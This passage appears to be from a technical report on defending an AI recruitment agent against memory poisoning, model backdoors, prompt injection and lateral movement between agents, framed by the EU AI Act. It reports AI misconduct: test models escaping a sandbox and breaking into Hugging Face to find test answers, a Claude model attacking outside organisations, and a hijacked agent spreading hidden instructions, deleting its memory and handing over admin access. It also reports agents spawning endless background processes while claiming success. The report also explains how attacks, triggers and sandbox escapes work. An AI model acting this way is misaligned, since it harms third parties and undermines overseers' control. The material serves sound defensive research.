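Dash and colleagues ran 3,240 test cases on two agents that used the same model. The malicious content entered memory in 34% of cases with OpenClaw and 67% with Hermes. Once there, it influenced a later session in 17% of cases with OpenClaw and 65% with Hermes. They attribute the gap to design, since Hermes saves more freely and loads its memory into every session, while OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the agent searches for them.

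The choice of model also matters. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) used documents to plant false memories in six models current in spring 2026. Some memories were meant to trigger actions, such as uploading files to an outside address. When the models managed their own memory, 91.5% of attempts to plant this kind of memory succeeded against GPT-5.5, compared with 6.5% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Attempts to plant false memories about a user's preferences or beliefs succeeded against Claude 64.2% of the time.

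A planted memory can stay dormant for a long time. In the tests of agent actions, the memory system retrieved it for at least 94% of related tasks but at most 18% of unrelated ones. A false note about payroll candidates might therefore have no effect until the employer next advertises a payroll job.

In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested 310 cases across 24 combinations of agent, model and memory software. Malicious content persisted in 84% of cases, and in 50% the agent later acted on it with the result the attacker intended. No memory software was safest with every agent and model, so the software company has to test its own combination.

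### Measures under the five verbs

Most of the useful measures are ordinary integrity controls, which restrict who can change data and reveal unauthorised changes. Measures that depend on recognising malicious content are weaker.

| Verb | Measure | Depends on | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Record the origin and date of every entry | Ordinary record-keeping | Established for tracing entries; doesn't block any |
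| Prevent | Verify signatures and hashes of models and data files | Cryptography | Established against tampering after signing |
| Prevent | Restrict who and what can write to the store and memory | Access control | Established against direct tampering; partial against text that strangers may submit |
| Detect | Look for unusual batches and near-duplicates | Content and statistics | Partial |
| Detect | Scan documents and notes for malicious text | Content | Partial; weak against plausible falsehoods |
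| Detect | Scan a model for backdoors | Unproven detection | Experimental |
| Respond | Quarantine suspect entries | Records of origin | Established, once someone knows what to isolate |
| Resolve | Restore the store from a dated snapshot | Ordinary backups | Established for the store; partial for decisions already made |
| Resolve | Replace a poisoned model, or retrain from a clean one | A trustworthy replacement | Established if the replacement is clean |
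| Resolve | Remove a backdoor from a poisoned model | Unproven repair | Experimental |
| Control | Deny tools to any model that reads retrieved text | Least privilege | Established for actions; doesn't protect scores |
| Control | Limit how many passages come from one source | Records of origin | Partial |

### Origins, signatures and write controls

A provenance record shows where an entry came from, when it arrived and which process wrote it. For an application in the store, the record would include the applicant number, the date and a hash of the file. The host program must write this record itself, because a manipulated model could label a stranger's claim as a recruiter's preference. When a note summarises several sources, it should inherit the trust level of the least trusted one.

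These records are especially useful for cleaning up a poisoned memory. *memorywire* (2026) compared seven ways of doing this, scored from 0 (no recovery) to 1 (full recovery). Deleting everything from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64. Detectors that checked only content scored 0.036. The test used only 30 planted entries, and memorywire's developers also created the benchmark.

A digital signature proves that a file came from the holder of a particular key and hasn't changed since it was signed. A hash from a trusted source proves only that the file hasn't changed. But a publisher can sign a model that already contains a backdoor. Model files can also contain ordinary malware that runs as soon as a program loads them, according to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). The company should scan model files for malware and prefer formats that can store only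 numbers.

The agent already has read-only access to the store, so write controls belong mainly in the monthly job. The job can hold back applications that have unconfirmed email addresses or that an earlier check flagged. This won't stop a patient attacker with five real addresses, because the store exists to accept applications from strangers.

The company can be much stricter with memory. The host program could accept only a few types of note, such as a recruiter's preferred interview times, and only from sessions in which the model has read no outside text. A recruiter could confirm each new preference. The agent would learn less from its work, but an applicant would have almost no way to insert anything into its memory.

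The host program must enforce this rule, because instructing the model not to save claims from documents is unreliable. Pulipaka and colleagues found that an optimised instruction of this kind cut the attack success rate against the model Kimi K2.6 to 6.2%, but an attack adapted to the instruction succeeded 64.6% of the time.

### What text filters miss

Poisoned text doesn't have to contain an instruction. The five applications that praise the certificate are false but contain no instructions, so a prompt injection filter has nothing to detect. Dash and colleagues tested four such filters on memory poisoning. PromptArmor, the best overall, caught 84% of the attacks with recognisable signs, such as explicit commands, but only 43% of those that resembled legitimate content. Adapting it to memory poisoning didn't help.

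*MemPoison* (2026) describes poisoned entries that are even harder to recognise because they cause harm only when the agent retrieves them together or when a trigger appears. It found that no single type of defence covered every stage of an attack.

Checks on groups of documents can catch what a filter for single documents misses. The company could look for applications that arrive in the same week with similar wording, or new ones that suddenly dominate the results for one job. These checks need few resources, but they also flag honest applicants who used the same CV template, so a person should review the flags.

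### Can anyone find a backdoor in a model?

Microsoft has built a scanner that looks for backdoors in models whose weights are available. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that created the backdoor, so the scanner prompts the model to reproduce fragments of its training data. It then tests strings from those fragments for signs of a trigger, such as output that suddenly becomes predictable.

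*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models poisoned with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The scanner is less reliable when the backdoor's output varies. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), a model with a different backdoor produced only one related text in 512 when sampled without a prompt, so memorised examples aren't always easy to extract.

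*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) built about 800 backdoored models with up to 70 billion parameters and found no method that reliably exposes every backdoor. The most successful method tried thousands of candidate triggers and ranked them by how often each produced the harmful behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 configurations. That result overstates what a defender could achieve, because the researchers had included the real trigger among the candidates.

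*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) presents a method for finding backdoor triggers without running the model. The method recovered part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models, but for none of the 16 backdoors where the attacker changed which parts of the model to train.

Defenders can also check each input for triggers while the model runs. *LoRAScan* (2026) does this for adapters, small add-ons that specialise a model. On a benchmark of known attacks, it rejected 98.5% of inputs with a trigger and accepted 96.6% of clean ones. Scanners that examine only the text do worse. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) tested several on a model that handles both text and images, and they detected almost none of the triggers made of inserted words.

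A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. Scanning downloaded models is still worthwhile, because it may catch a careless attacker.

### Quarantine and rollback

The company quarantines an entry by moving it where the agent's searches cannot reach it, without deleting it. This preserves the evidence and makes mistakes easy to reverse.

Suppose the company saves a snapshot of the store just before each monthly job. In May, a recruiter notices that the agent keeps praising the same unfamiliar certificate.

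| Date | Event | Applications in the store |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March | Snapshot | 50,000 |
| 31 March | The job adds 2,000 applications, including the five planted ones | 52,000 |
| 30 April | Snapshot, after which the job adds 2,000 more | 54,000 |
| 20 May | The recruiter reports the problem | 54,000 |

The company could then proceed as follows:

1. **Stop the spread.** It pauses the monthly job and has the agent score CVs without comparisons.
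2. **Find the last clean state.** The provenance records show that all five applications entered the store on 31 March, so the snapshot from just before the job is clean.
3. **Rebuild.** It restores the 50,000 applications from that snapshot, then adds the March and April applications again without the five. The store now holds 53,995.
4. **Repeat deletions.** If applicants have had their data erased since 31 March, the company deletes it again, because the snapshot has brought it back.
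5. **Trace the effects.** The agent scored about 3,300 CVs between 1 April and 20 May. If the company logged which passages it retrieved each time, it may find that only 80 scores used a planted application. Without that log, it would have to redo all 3,300.
6. **Clean the memory.** It quarantines every note based on those 80 scores.

If the company is certain that the five planted applications are the only ones, it can delete them. Otherwise, restoring the snapshot is safer, because the company can check each later application before adding it back. The attack went unnoticed for 50 days, so a company that kept snapshots for only 30 days would have had no clean one left.

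Step 6 is easy to forget. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that a rollback must include summaries and other entries derived from the poisoned one. The host program should remove these entries by their record numbers, because agents are unreliable at cleaning their own memory. When Chen and colleagues asked agents to do it, the agents removed or neutralised the malicious content in 86% of cases, but they managed this without losing any legitimate memories they were supposed to keep in only 56%.

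A rollback can't unsend a rejection email, and it can cause new errors. *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns that an agent restored to an earlier state may repeat actions such as payments. The recruitment agent might invite the same candidates twice unless the host program keeps a separate record of sent emails. Only 27 of the 435 works in that survey offered any form of rollback.

Poison in a model's weights is harder to remove than a poisoned document in a retrieval store, so the practical remedy is to switch to another model. Hughes and colleagues tried deleting parts of backdoored models. In one experiment, deleting half of certain components roughly halved the success of a backdoor that suppressed refusals, but it also lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by about a quarter. After heavier deletion, a backdoor that made responses negative became more effective.

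### Limiting what retrieved text can cause

The company should treat retrieved applications and saved notes like a newly arrived CV. A model that reads them should have no tools, and a note must never grant a permission or change the recipient of an email. The same limits help against a backdoored model. If the model can output only a number from 0 to 10, a trigger in a CV can change that number but can't make the agent send out files.

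The score needs other protection. The host program could take at most one of the five comparison passages from any one month. This would limit the certificate firm to one passage instead of five, unless the firm spread its applications over five months.

A stronger option is to compare facts instead of text. Ordinary code could take the median years of experience among the five earlier applicants. Two planted applications among the five can't push the median outside the range of the honest values, but three can. With 51 earlier applicants, the firm would need to plant 26. The simplest solution is to score each CV only against the job requirements.

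### When someone else trained the model

The recruitment agent's provider has never seen its language model's training data. If it uses the model through the developer's online service, it can't scan the weights either, so it depends on its written agreement with the developer under Article 25(4). The article doesn't list specific items, but for poisoning a provider could reasonably ask for:

- the main sources of the training data, and how the developer screened them
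- the results of any backdoor tests, including which types of backdoor they covered
- an exact version identifier and advance notice of changes
- a prompt warning if the developer discovers poisoning
- access for the provider's own tests

A small company may have little power to negotiate this with a large developer. If it downloads an open general-purpose model instead, Article 25(4) still applies, but the company may have nobody to sign an agreement with. It should then record which information it couldn't get and rely more on limiting what the model can do.

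Before adopting a model, the company should run an acceptance test, for instance on a fixed set of CVs that recruiters have already scored. This reveals general problems but is unlikely to expose a backdoor. If a trigger phrase occurs in one CV in 100,000, a test with 2,000 CVs has only about a 2% chance of including it. General ability tests don't help much either, because in experiments by Hughes and colleagues, backdoored models' average scores stayed within about 2.5% of those of clean models. Scores on a truthfulness test shifted by up to 10%, but a company would need to compare them with the scores of a clean version of the same model to notice.

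Version pinning means using one exact version of a model until the company decides to change it. For a downloaded model, the company can enforce this by checking the file's hash each time the model loads, which is an established safeguard against unnoticed changes. For an online service, pinning is only partial, because the company has to trust that the developer runs the version it names. Pinning also delays upgrades to newer models, which often resist prompt injection better, so the company should set a date for testing the next version.

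### Data governance and feedback loops

Article 10 of the Act sets quality requirements for the data that providers use to train, validate and test high-risk systems. Providers must consider where the data came from and examine it for bias. The article doesn't mention poisoning, but the provenance records that providers keep for Article 10 can also help them defend against it.

If the software company fine-tunes a model on past hiring decisions, these requirements cover that data. If it trains nothing, the requirements probably apply only to its test data under Article 10(6). The test data still needs protection, because someone who can alter the test CVs or their expected scores can make a poisoned model appear sound.

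The retrieval store is better described as input data, the Act's term for data the system uses to produce an output, and fits neither of the other two categories. Article 26(4) requires deployers to ensure that the input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative. The employer therefore shares responsibility for the store with the software company, whose security duty comes from Article 15(5).

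Poisoning can also start a feedback loop. Suppose the planted applications raise the scores of candidates who hold the certificate. Recruiters then shortlist more of them, and the agent records that successful payroll candidates tend to have it. The bias now rests on genuine applications and real decisions, so it would remain even if the company deleted the five planted applications. Hermes is exposed to a similar loop. According to Dash and colleagues, it keeps refining its saved procedures and treats any step that ran without an error as validated, even one that an attacker planted.

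Regular fine-tuning on the agent's own past scores would come much closer to what the feedback rule in Article 15(4) covers, as Nolte and colleagues read it, than saving notes does. In both cases, the company should keep the agent's scores, and notes based on them, out of the evidence for later scores, and feed back only the judgements of people who assessed candidates without seeing the agent's score. This is an established way to break the direct feedback loop, but it is only a partial safeguard because the agent still influences which candidates those people meet.

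## Lateral movement and the containment of a compromised agent

If an attacker takes control of one agent despite the measures described so far, the damage depends on what else the attacker can reach through that agent. Most measures against lateral movement therefore fall under "control" in Article 15(5).

### How an attack spreads

An agent is exposed to the spread of both ordinary malware and malicious prompts. Ordinary malware spreads by exploiting networks, stealing credentials or abusing trust between systems. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes how malicious prompts can spread through the existing connections of an application built on a language model, for instance to other agents, other programs on the same device or other users.

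Shared credentials are the simplest path from one agent to another. If two agents use the same account, whoever controls one has the other's rights. Storing several agents' tokens in one configuration file has the same effect.

An agent may read a note in shared memory days after another agent saved it. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) points out that a restart or a scheduled job can come between the write and the read, so a filter that checks one exchange at a time may miss the connection.

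Messages are a third path. According to the same paper, an agent with few rights can influence one with many if the second agent treats the first one's output as part of its working context. The recruitment agent could influence the scheduling agent this way.

Something similar can happen inside a single agent. Each tool's description is part of the model's prompt, so a malicious description of one tool can change how the model uses the others. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) notes that scanners that reject any description mentioning another tool miss subtler influence. These scanners also flag harmless descriptions, such as those for two-step verification.

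Finally, an attacker who can run code on the agent's server, as the file converter could, can read files and start other programs there. The server can often connect to machines on the internal network that nobody listed as tools, such as backup systems and file shares.

### Counting what one agent can reach

Suppose the software company divides the recruitment work among five agents, which need eight tools in all. In the simplest arrangement, every agent can use every tool. Alternatively, each agent can use only the two tools its job requires.

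| Agent | Tools |
|---|---|
| Screening | File reader, applicant tracking system |
| Comparison | Application store, applicant tracking system |
| Scheduling | Calendar, HR database |
| Correspondence | Mailbox, calendar |
| Job adverts | Web search, advert editor |

The attacker most likely starts with the screening agent, because it reads strangers' CVs. Suppose the company has not yet removed the tools from the model that reads them.

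| Arrangement | Permissions in total | Tools the hijacked screening agent can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent has all eight tools | 40 | 8 |
| Two tools each, no free text between agents | 10 | 2 |
| The same, but agents exchange free-text notes in the applicant tracking system | 10 | 3 |
| Two tools each, with free-text messages from screening to scheduling and from scheduling to correspondence | 10 | 5 |
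| Two tools each, with unrestricted messages between all agents | 10 | 8 |

Dividing the tools among the agents cuts the screening agent's reach by 75%, but unrestricted messaging restores all of it. The screening agent can't open the mailbox, but it can ask the correspondence agent to send an email. If the correspondence agent complies, it acts as a confused deputy, using its own permissions for an agent that lacks them. Even without messages, the screening agent can reach the application store through the notes that the comparison agent reads.

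These figures are upper limits because they assume that the other agents obey the hostile text and that their host programs permit the resulting actions. But a hijacked agent can try many times. If the correspondence agent obeys one hostile message in ten, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it obeys at least one of 20 is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Unlike a job applicant, a hijacked agent may get 20 replies within minutes and can adapt its next message to each one.

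The count also gives every tool equal weight, but the company should give more weight to the mailbox and the HR database than to the advert editor.

### What happened to six deployed agents

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) had 20 AI researchers attack six agents for two weeks to test how the agents would behave. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The agents had persistent memory, email, accounts on the chat service Discord and unrestricted shell access, meaning they could run any command on their machine. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

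In the clearest case of spread, a researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory. The researcher, who could still edit the document, later added instructions disguised as holidays. Ash then tried to make other agents shut down, removed people from the server and, without being asked, sent the link to another agent. Running the agents on separate virtual machines did not stop the attack, because it spread as ordinary text.

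Other attempts failed. An agent refused to post a disguised broadcast meant to make other agents leak data. Two agents, Doug and Mira, discussed a researcher's suspicious requests and agreed on a more cautious policy, so communication between agents can spread warnings as well as attacks.

Two agents that check each other may not be independent safeguards. A researcher told the agents Doug and Mira that someone had stolen their owner's Discord account. Both rejected the claim after asking that account for confirmation, and each took the other's agreement as support. Their conclusion was correct, but a thief in control of the account could have given them the same answer.

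Shapira and colleagues show that these paths exist, but they deliberately didn't estimate failure rates, so their study can't supply the probability for the calculation above. In the constitution case, they documented that Ash passed on the link, but not that the second agent obeyed it. People also prompted most of the agents' actions, and the agents had far broader rights than a commercial recruitment product should have.

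### What surveys show about defences

Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, reviewed 128 papers from 2023 to October 2025 and compared the defences of six open-source agents. They conclude that practical, general-purpose defences "remain largely elusive". None of the six agents had identity management or tracked how untrusted data influences later actions. Only two divided privileges among their components. All six kept logs, but none combined them with automatic detection of suspicious behaviour.

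The survey didn't measure how attacks spread across tools, and the six agents are still changing, so we can't conclude that present defences fail to stop such spread. But Kim and colleagues find that privilege separation has mostly been tested in simplified environments, and that the best way to divide an agent into parts with minimal rights remains unsettled. A provider therefore can't assume that a design which worked in a paper will contain an attack on its own product.

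*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) likewise finds no single strategy that is robust in every respect. It lists "prompt infection", in which malicious prompts spread from agent to agent, among the attacks that defences cover least. It adds that the gaps may be narrower in industry than in published research.

A separate work with the same main title as Shapira and colleagues' study, *Agents of Chaos* (2026), catalogues 284 attacks and 452 safeguards, with 660 explicit links between them. Each safeguard is linked to about 1.5 attacks on average, which suggests that a provider needs to combine several measures. But these measures can interfere with one another. Kim and colleagues give the example of a filter that strips out safety instructions that a later check relies on.

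### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models under test had escaped an environment with restricted network access and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were looking for the answers to the test, and no outside attacker was directing them. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

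The European Commission's inquiries into these incidents concern the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, not Article 15. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, links the inquiries to the duty of developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks. Nannini and colleagues explain that Chapter V of the Act contains the duties for such models, while Chapter III contains those for high-risk systems, including Article 15. By 6 December the Commission had only requested information, though Stanciuc reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January.

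### A separate identity for each agent

Each agent should have its own account and credentials, so that the screening agent's account can't open the mailbox even if an attacker controls it. The company can also cut off one agent without stopping the others, and can tell from its logs which agent acted.

Giving each agent its own identity is an established way to prevent one agent from directly using another's rights. This fails when several agents run on the same server under the same operating system account, because a program that one agent starts can then read the others' credentials. Binding tokens to keys doesn't help if the program can read the keys too. This mistake is easy to make because, as Kim and colleagues report, many agent frameworks guide developers to store keys in unencrypted environment variables.

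Separate identities also don't prevent one agent from sending instructions to another. The service can limit the effect of those instructions by authorising each action, but it will still allow anything the second agent has the right to do.

### Sandboxed execution

A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files, programs and network connections a program can use. According to Kim and colleagues, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs shell commands in a sandbox by default. The commands can access the working folder but not the network, and a user must approve any command that needs more access.

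In the recruitment example, the file converter could run in a sandbox that contains a single CV. The host program would collect the converted file and delete the sandbox. A malicious converter could still falsify that CV, but it couldn't read the tokens or other applicants' files.

Sandboxes often fail because someone left an opening in them. An early version of AutoGPT, a popular open-source agent that Kim and colleagues examined, could overwrite the file that configured its own container, a common type of sandbox. After a restart, the altered settings could give an attacker control of the computer outside the container. The developers fixed this by making the file read-only. OpenAI's models escaped their test environment through a previously unknown flaw in a program it let them use to install software packages.

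Sandboxing is an established measure against programs that try to use files or connections outside their limits. It offers only partial protection against an attacker who can find new flaws in the sandbox, and OpenAI's incident shows that capable models can now do this themselves. A virtual machine is usually a stronger barrier than a container, because containers share the host's operating system kernel. Neither stops harmful text from leaving through a permitted channel, as happened with Ash.

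### Allow-lists for outgoing connections

An allow-list for outgoing connections names the destinations an agent's server may contact, and a gateway blocks everything else. The screening agent might need only the language model's online service, the applicant tracking system and the authorization server. If an attacker took control of the agent, the gateway would stop it from sending CVs to the attacker's server or downloading more software.

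The gateway should run where the agent can't change it, and it should check the complete destination, because an agent can bypass a partial check. For example, AutoGPT's allow-list for shell commands examined only the first word of a line, so a forbidden command could follow a permitted one.

An allow-list can't stop data theft through a permitted service. If the list includes a public file-sharing site, an attacker can open an account there and collect the stolen data. OpenAI found that its models had used one outside account as a relay and another to store data. A permitted domain can also become dangerous if its registration expires and someone else registers it.

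The mailbox is a harder case because the gateway must allow the mail service, but the recipient's address is inside the encrypted request. The host program or the mail service therefore has to check recipients separately.

Allow-lists are an established way to block connections to unlisted destinations, but they only partly protect against data theft. They also don't suit every agent. The job adverts agent searches the web, so a short list would make it useless. The company should instead keep personal data away from it.

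### Network segmentation and zero trust

Segmentation divides an internal network into zones and permits only specified connections between them. The scheduling agent's zone would connect to the calendar and the HR database, but not to payroll, the backups or the other agents' servers. An attacker who takes over the scheduling agent's server could then attack far fewer machines.

Segmentation is more effective under zero-trust principles, for which NIST's Special Publication 800-207 is a standard reference. Under zero trust, a device or program is not trusted merely because it is inside the company's network. The HR database would therefore check the scheduling agent's identity and rights even though the request comes from an approved zone. Kim and colleagues recommend a closely related principle, complete mediation, under which a system verifies and authorises all access to sensitive resources.

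The weak points are often services that every zone needs, such as a log server, a backup system or a store of software packages. An attacker who compromises one of these may be able to reach every zone. OpenAI's models exploited a shared package service, then moved through the research environment until they reached a machine with internet access. The rules separating zones also weaken over time, for example when an engineer opens a temporary connection to fix a fault and forgets to close it.

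Segmentation is an established way to block connections that the rules forbid. It doesn't protect against harmful requests sent over a permitted connection, so a hijacked scheduling agent could still misuse the calendar.

### Authenticated messages between agents

An agent's host program can sign each message with a private key, and the recipient's host program can check the signature. A timestamp and a unique number in each message let the recipient reject replayed messages, as with DPoP proofs.

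Display names alone are a poor way to verify identity. In one of Shapira and colleagues' tests, a researcher changed their Discord display name to match the name of the agent Ash's owner. Ash detected the trick in the existing channel because the researcher's user ID had stayed the same. In a new private channel, Ash accepted the false name, deleted its own memory files and reassigned administrative access. The impostor was a person, but another agent could use the same trick on an agent that relies on display names.

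Signatures are an established measure against impersonation and altered messages. They don't help when the sender is compromised, because its host program still puts valid signatures on hostile messages.

### Treating another agent's output as untrusted

The scheduling agent should treat text from the screening agent as cautiously as it would a CV from a stranger. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends treating tool outputs as untrusted observations instead of instructions, and using fixed policies to control how data moves between tools. Both recommendations also suit messages from other agents.

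For routine tasks, the host program can replace free text with fixed fields, such as an applicant number and a choice of dates. This cuts the screening agent's reach in the earlier count from eight tools back to two, provided the notes in the applicant tracking system also use fixed fields. If a task needs free text, a model without tools should read it, and the host program should pass the text on together with the record of its origin.

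Fixed fields and models without tools are both established measures against unwanted actions, but a hijacked screening agent could still invite the wrong applicant. Fixed fields also stop agents from exchanging useful advice freely. In Shapira and colleagues' study, an agent named Doug taught another agent, Mira, how to download research papers, and the two worked out together why the first method had failed.

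Some researchers try to preserve free communication by monitoring it. *Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems* (2026) describes systems that represent messages as a graph and remove suspicious links. It finds that such methods mostly fail to connect an agent's decisions with the resulting file and network activity. Such monitoring is experimental, and the company shouldn't use it as a reason to allow unrestricted messages.

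### A stop mechanism outside the agent

Telling an agent to stop is not enough, because background processes it started can continue after the conversation ends. Shapira and colleagues found that agents turned short requests into such processes, with no end point, and then reported success. Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, separately calls for a stop button or a similar procedure where appropriate and proportionate.

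The company needs a separate control program that can halt all of an agent's processes, close its network connections and revoke its credentials. The agent must have no rights over this program. All three steps matter, because an attacker can still use a stolen token after the agent has stopped.

This is an established way to halt software, since the operating system or cloud platform enforces it. It only partly protects against lateral movement, because somebody has to recognise the attack in time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June. On-call staff traced it to the agents but decided the evaluation didn't need to stop.

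The company can make some of these decisions in advance. For example, it could set the control program to stop the screening agent automatically if the agent tries to contact an unlisted address. A false alarm would delay some scores, but recruiters could read the most urgent CVs themselves.

An attacker might also use the stop mechanism to disrupt recruitment, so the mechanism should accept manual commands only from authenticated staff. It must be able to stop either one agent or the whole group. If the five agents exchange free text, the company has to assume that the attack has reached all of them. If they exchange only fixed fields, and the logs show no other contact, the company can stop the screening agent and let the other four continue.

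## Testing whether the measures hold

The software company can check in an afternoon whether its stop mechanism works. It starts the screening agent, gives the stop command, and confirms that no process or connection remains and that the mail service rejects the agent's token. The company can't check resistance to prompt injection this way, because nobody can try every possible CV. It can only estimate how often attacks succeed, and the estimate depends on who attacks, how often they try and what they want.

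### Pass-or-fail checks and estimates

A pass-or-fail check suits measures whose effect follows from their design, including most of those graded as established. Measures that depend on a model's judgement need an estimate of how well they work.

| Measure | Test | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Key-bound token | Send the token from a second computer that lacks the key | The service refuses |
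| Access rights in the store | Request a file outside the recruiter's 120 | The store refuses |
| Allow-list for connections | Contact an unlisted address from the agent's server | The gateway blocks and logs the attempt |
| Snapshot of the store | Restore it on a test server | Searches work and no application is missing |
| Filter on incoming CVs | Run it on labelled hostile and honest CVs | An estimated catch rate and false-alarm rate |
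| Model's resistance to planted instructions | Have skilled testers attack it many times | An estimated attack success rate with an upper bound |

Each test that expects a refusal needs a matching legitimate request that should succeed. A mail service that is down also refuses a stolen token, so the refusal is evidence that the measure works only if the legitimate request succeeds a moment later. A passed test covers only the setting the company tested. The recruitment system holds five tokens for services with different rules, so it needs five replay tests.

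### The tests in prEN 18282

The free sample from CEN-CENELEC contains only the headings of clause 11, on verification and testing, so the right-hand column below gives one reading of each heading, applied to the recruitment agent.

| Heading in clause 11 | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Poisoning resistance testing | Add five invented applications to a copy of the store and count the scores that change |
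| Adversarial testing | Plant instructions in CVs and emails |
| Confidentiality testing | Try to extract the system prompt or another applicant's data |
| Model or algorithm exploitation testing | Submit extreme inputs, such as a 300-page CV, and check that scoring fails safely |
| Composite and red-team testing | Let testers attempt the whole attack, from the CV to the mailbox |

A red team is a group that attacks a system on its owner's behalf. Other headings cover which life-cycle events should trigger testing, what the attacker is assumed to know, and when a result is good enough. None mentions tokens or permissions, so the provider has to add the conventional checks itself.

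The draft's scope includes "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal. But the draft is unlikely to give providers a table of limits. According to DIN's contents list, the acceptance criteria take up less than a page, which is hardly enough to set figures for every kind of high-risk system. Outsiders can also see little of how the drafters choose these criteria. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports a 27 November request to the Commission about this problem.

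### Fix the attacker's knowledge and budget

A success rate means little unless the company specifies what the attacker can do. *AttriGuard* (2026), which presents a defence against prompt injection, gives a usable example. Its attacker has 200 attempts per test case and can see how the agent behaves, but not the model's internal states.

Testing the recruitment agent requires at least two attacker profiles. An ordinary applicant knows the job advertisement, submits one CV and learns nothing from a rejection. A determined applicant buys or borrows the software, tries 200 versions on that copy and submits the best one. A company that tests only against the first profile will miss the attacks most likely to succeed.

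Even the determined applicant doesn't know the real agent's memory, store or earlier conversations, which differ from the copy's. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* accounts for this by testing each attack on varied conversation histories that the attacker has not seen. An attack that works with only one history is less dangerous than one that works with most.

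The number of attempts is an imperfect measure of effort. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) compared four automated attackers and found that one attempt by the most demanding took over 20 times as much computing as one by the least demanding. It therefore gave all four equal computing resources in its main comparison. Effort also includes preparation. *AutoDojo* (2026) trained two rival attack programs for longer and found that both did better against nearly every defence. The test report should state the number of attempts, the computing used and, for human testers, their hours and experience.

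### Choose realistic tasks

Each scenario combines a normal task, a place where the attacker's text could plausibly appear and a harmful result. In the Gray Swan competition, Dziemian and colleagues chose harmful actions close to the agent's ordinary work, such as marking an urgent email as read. A similar action for the recruitment agent would be inviting the wrong applicant, which is harder for the model to recognise as suspicious than wiping a server.

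The company should first confirm that the agent can carry out the harmful action. Damianakis and Psounis gave their target model each attacker's goal as if it were the user's request, and tried each goal up to 50 times. If the agent can't book an interview when a recruiter asks, its failure to book one for an attacker doesn't show that it resists attacks.

Where possible, a program should decide whether an attack succeeded by checking which tool calls the agent made or which record changed, without treating the agent's own account as evidence. Some results still need judgement, such as whether the final reply hides the attack. Dziemian and colleagues used a language model to score such replies from 0 to 10, with a pass mark taken from earlier competitions and not tuned on their own data. A company that uses a model this way should have people check a sample of the model's verdicts.

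A test for manipulated scores needs to include unchanged CVs for comparison, because a model may score the same CV differently on two occasions. Suppose rescoring an unchanged CV raises its score in 8% of cases, and adding a planted instruction raises it in 11%. The instruction then accounts for only about three percentage points, but without the comparison the company would attribute all 11 to it.

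### Measure attack success and usefulness together

An agent that refuses every request is immune to prompt injection, so *AgentSecBench* (2026) pairs each attack with a harmless version of the same task to avoid rewarding such a defence. It also tests every defence against the same attack, because one that faced weaker attacks would look better than the others.

Security measures can make an agent much worse at its normal tasks. Damianakis and Psounis took attacks that had succeeded against an unprotected agent and replayed them against three system-level defences. Only 2.6% to 8.3% of the attacks worked again, but the defences lowered the agent's success rate at its normal tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points. The attacks were not adapted to these defences, so the security benefit is probably smaller than these results suggest.

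For the recruitment agent, usefulness includes how closely its scores match those of experienced recruiters. The company should choose the measure before testing. Nolte and colleagues point out that a model can look more robust under one accuracy metric than under another, so a provider that chooses afterwards may be tempted to pick the more flattering one. If planted instructions inflate one score in 50 by five points, the average score rises by only 0.1, but that one inflated score can put the wrong person on a shortlist of ten.

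An overall figure can also hide unequal treatment. Nolte and colleagues read Annex IV as requiring accuracy figures for the specific groups the system will be used on. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of honest CVs overall may flag 6% of those written with a screen reader or translated by software.

### Let the testers adapt

A fixed attack list is easy to run and repeat, but it mainly measures resistance to that list. In Damianakis and Psounis's tests on the open model Qwen3.6-35B, AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded in 10.4% of scenarios. Two versions of their adaptive program, each making more than 500 attempts per scenario, together succeeded in 70.6%. Against the more resistant Claude Haiku 5.5, the standard attack succeeded in four of 97 scenarios and the adaptive program in six, a difference too small to mean much.

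Adapting an attack to a defence doesn't always make it more successful. According to SecurityWeek, adaptive attacks raised the success rate against defences for Google's Gemini 2.0 in 16 of 24 cases, but not in the other eight. The company should therefore test with both adaptive and non-adaptive attacks and report the higher success rate.

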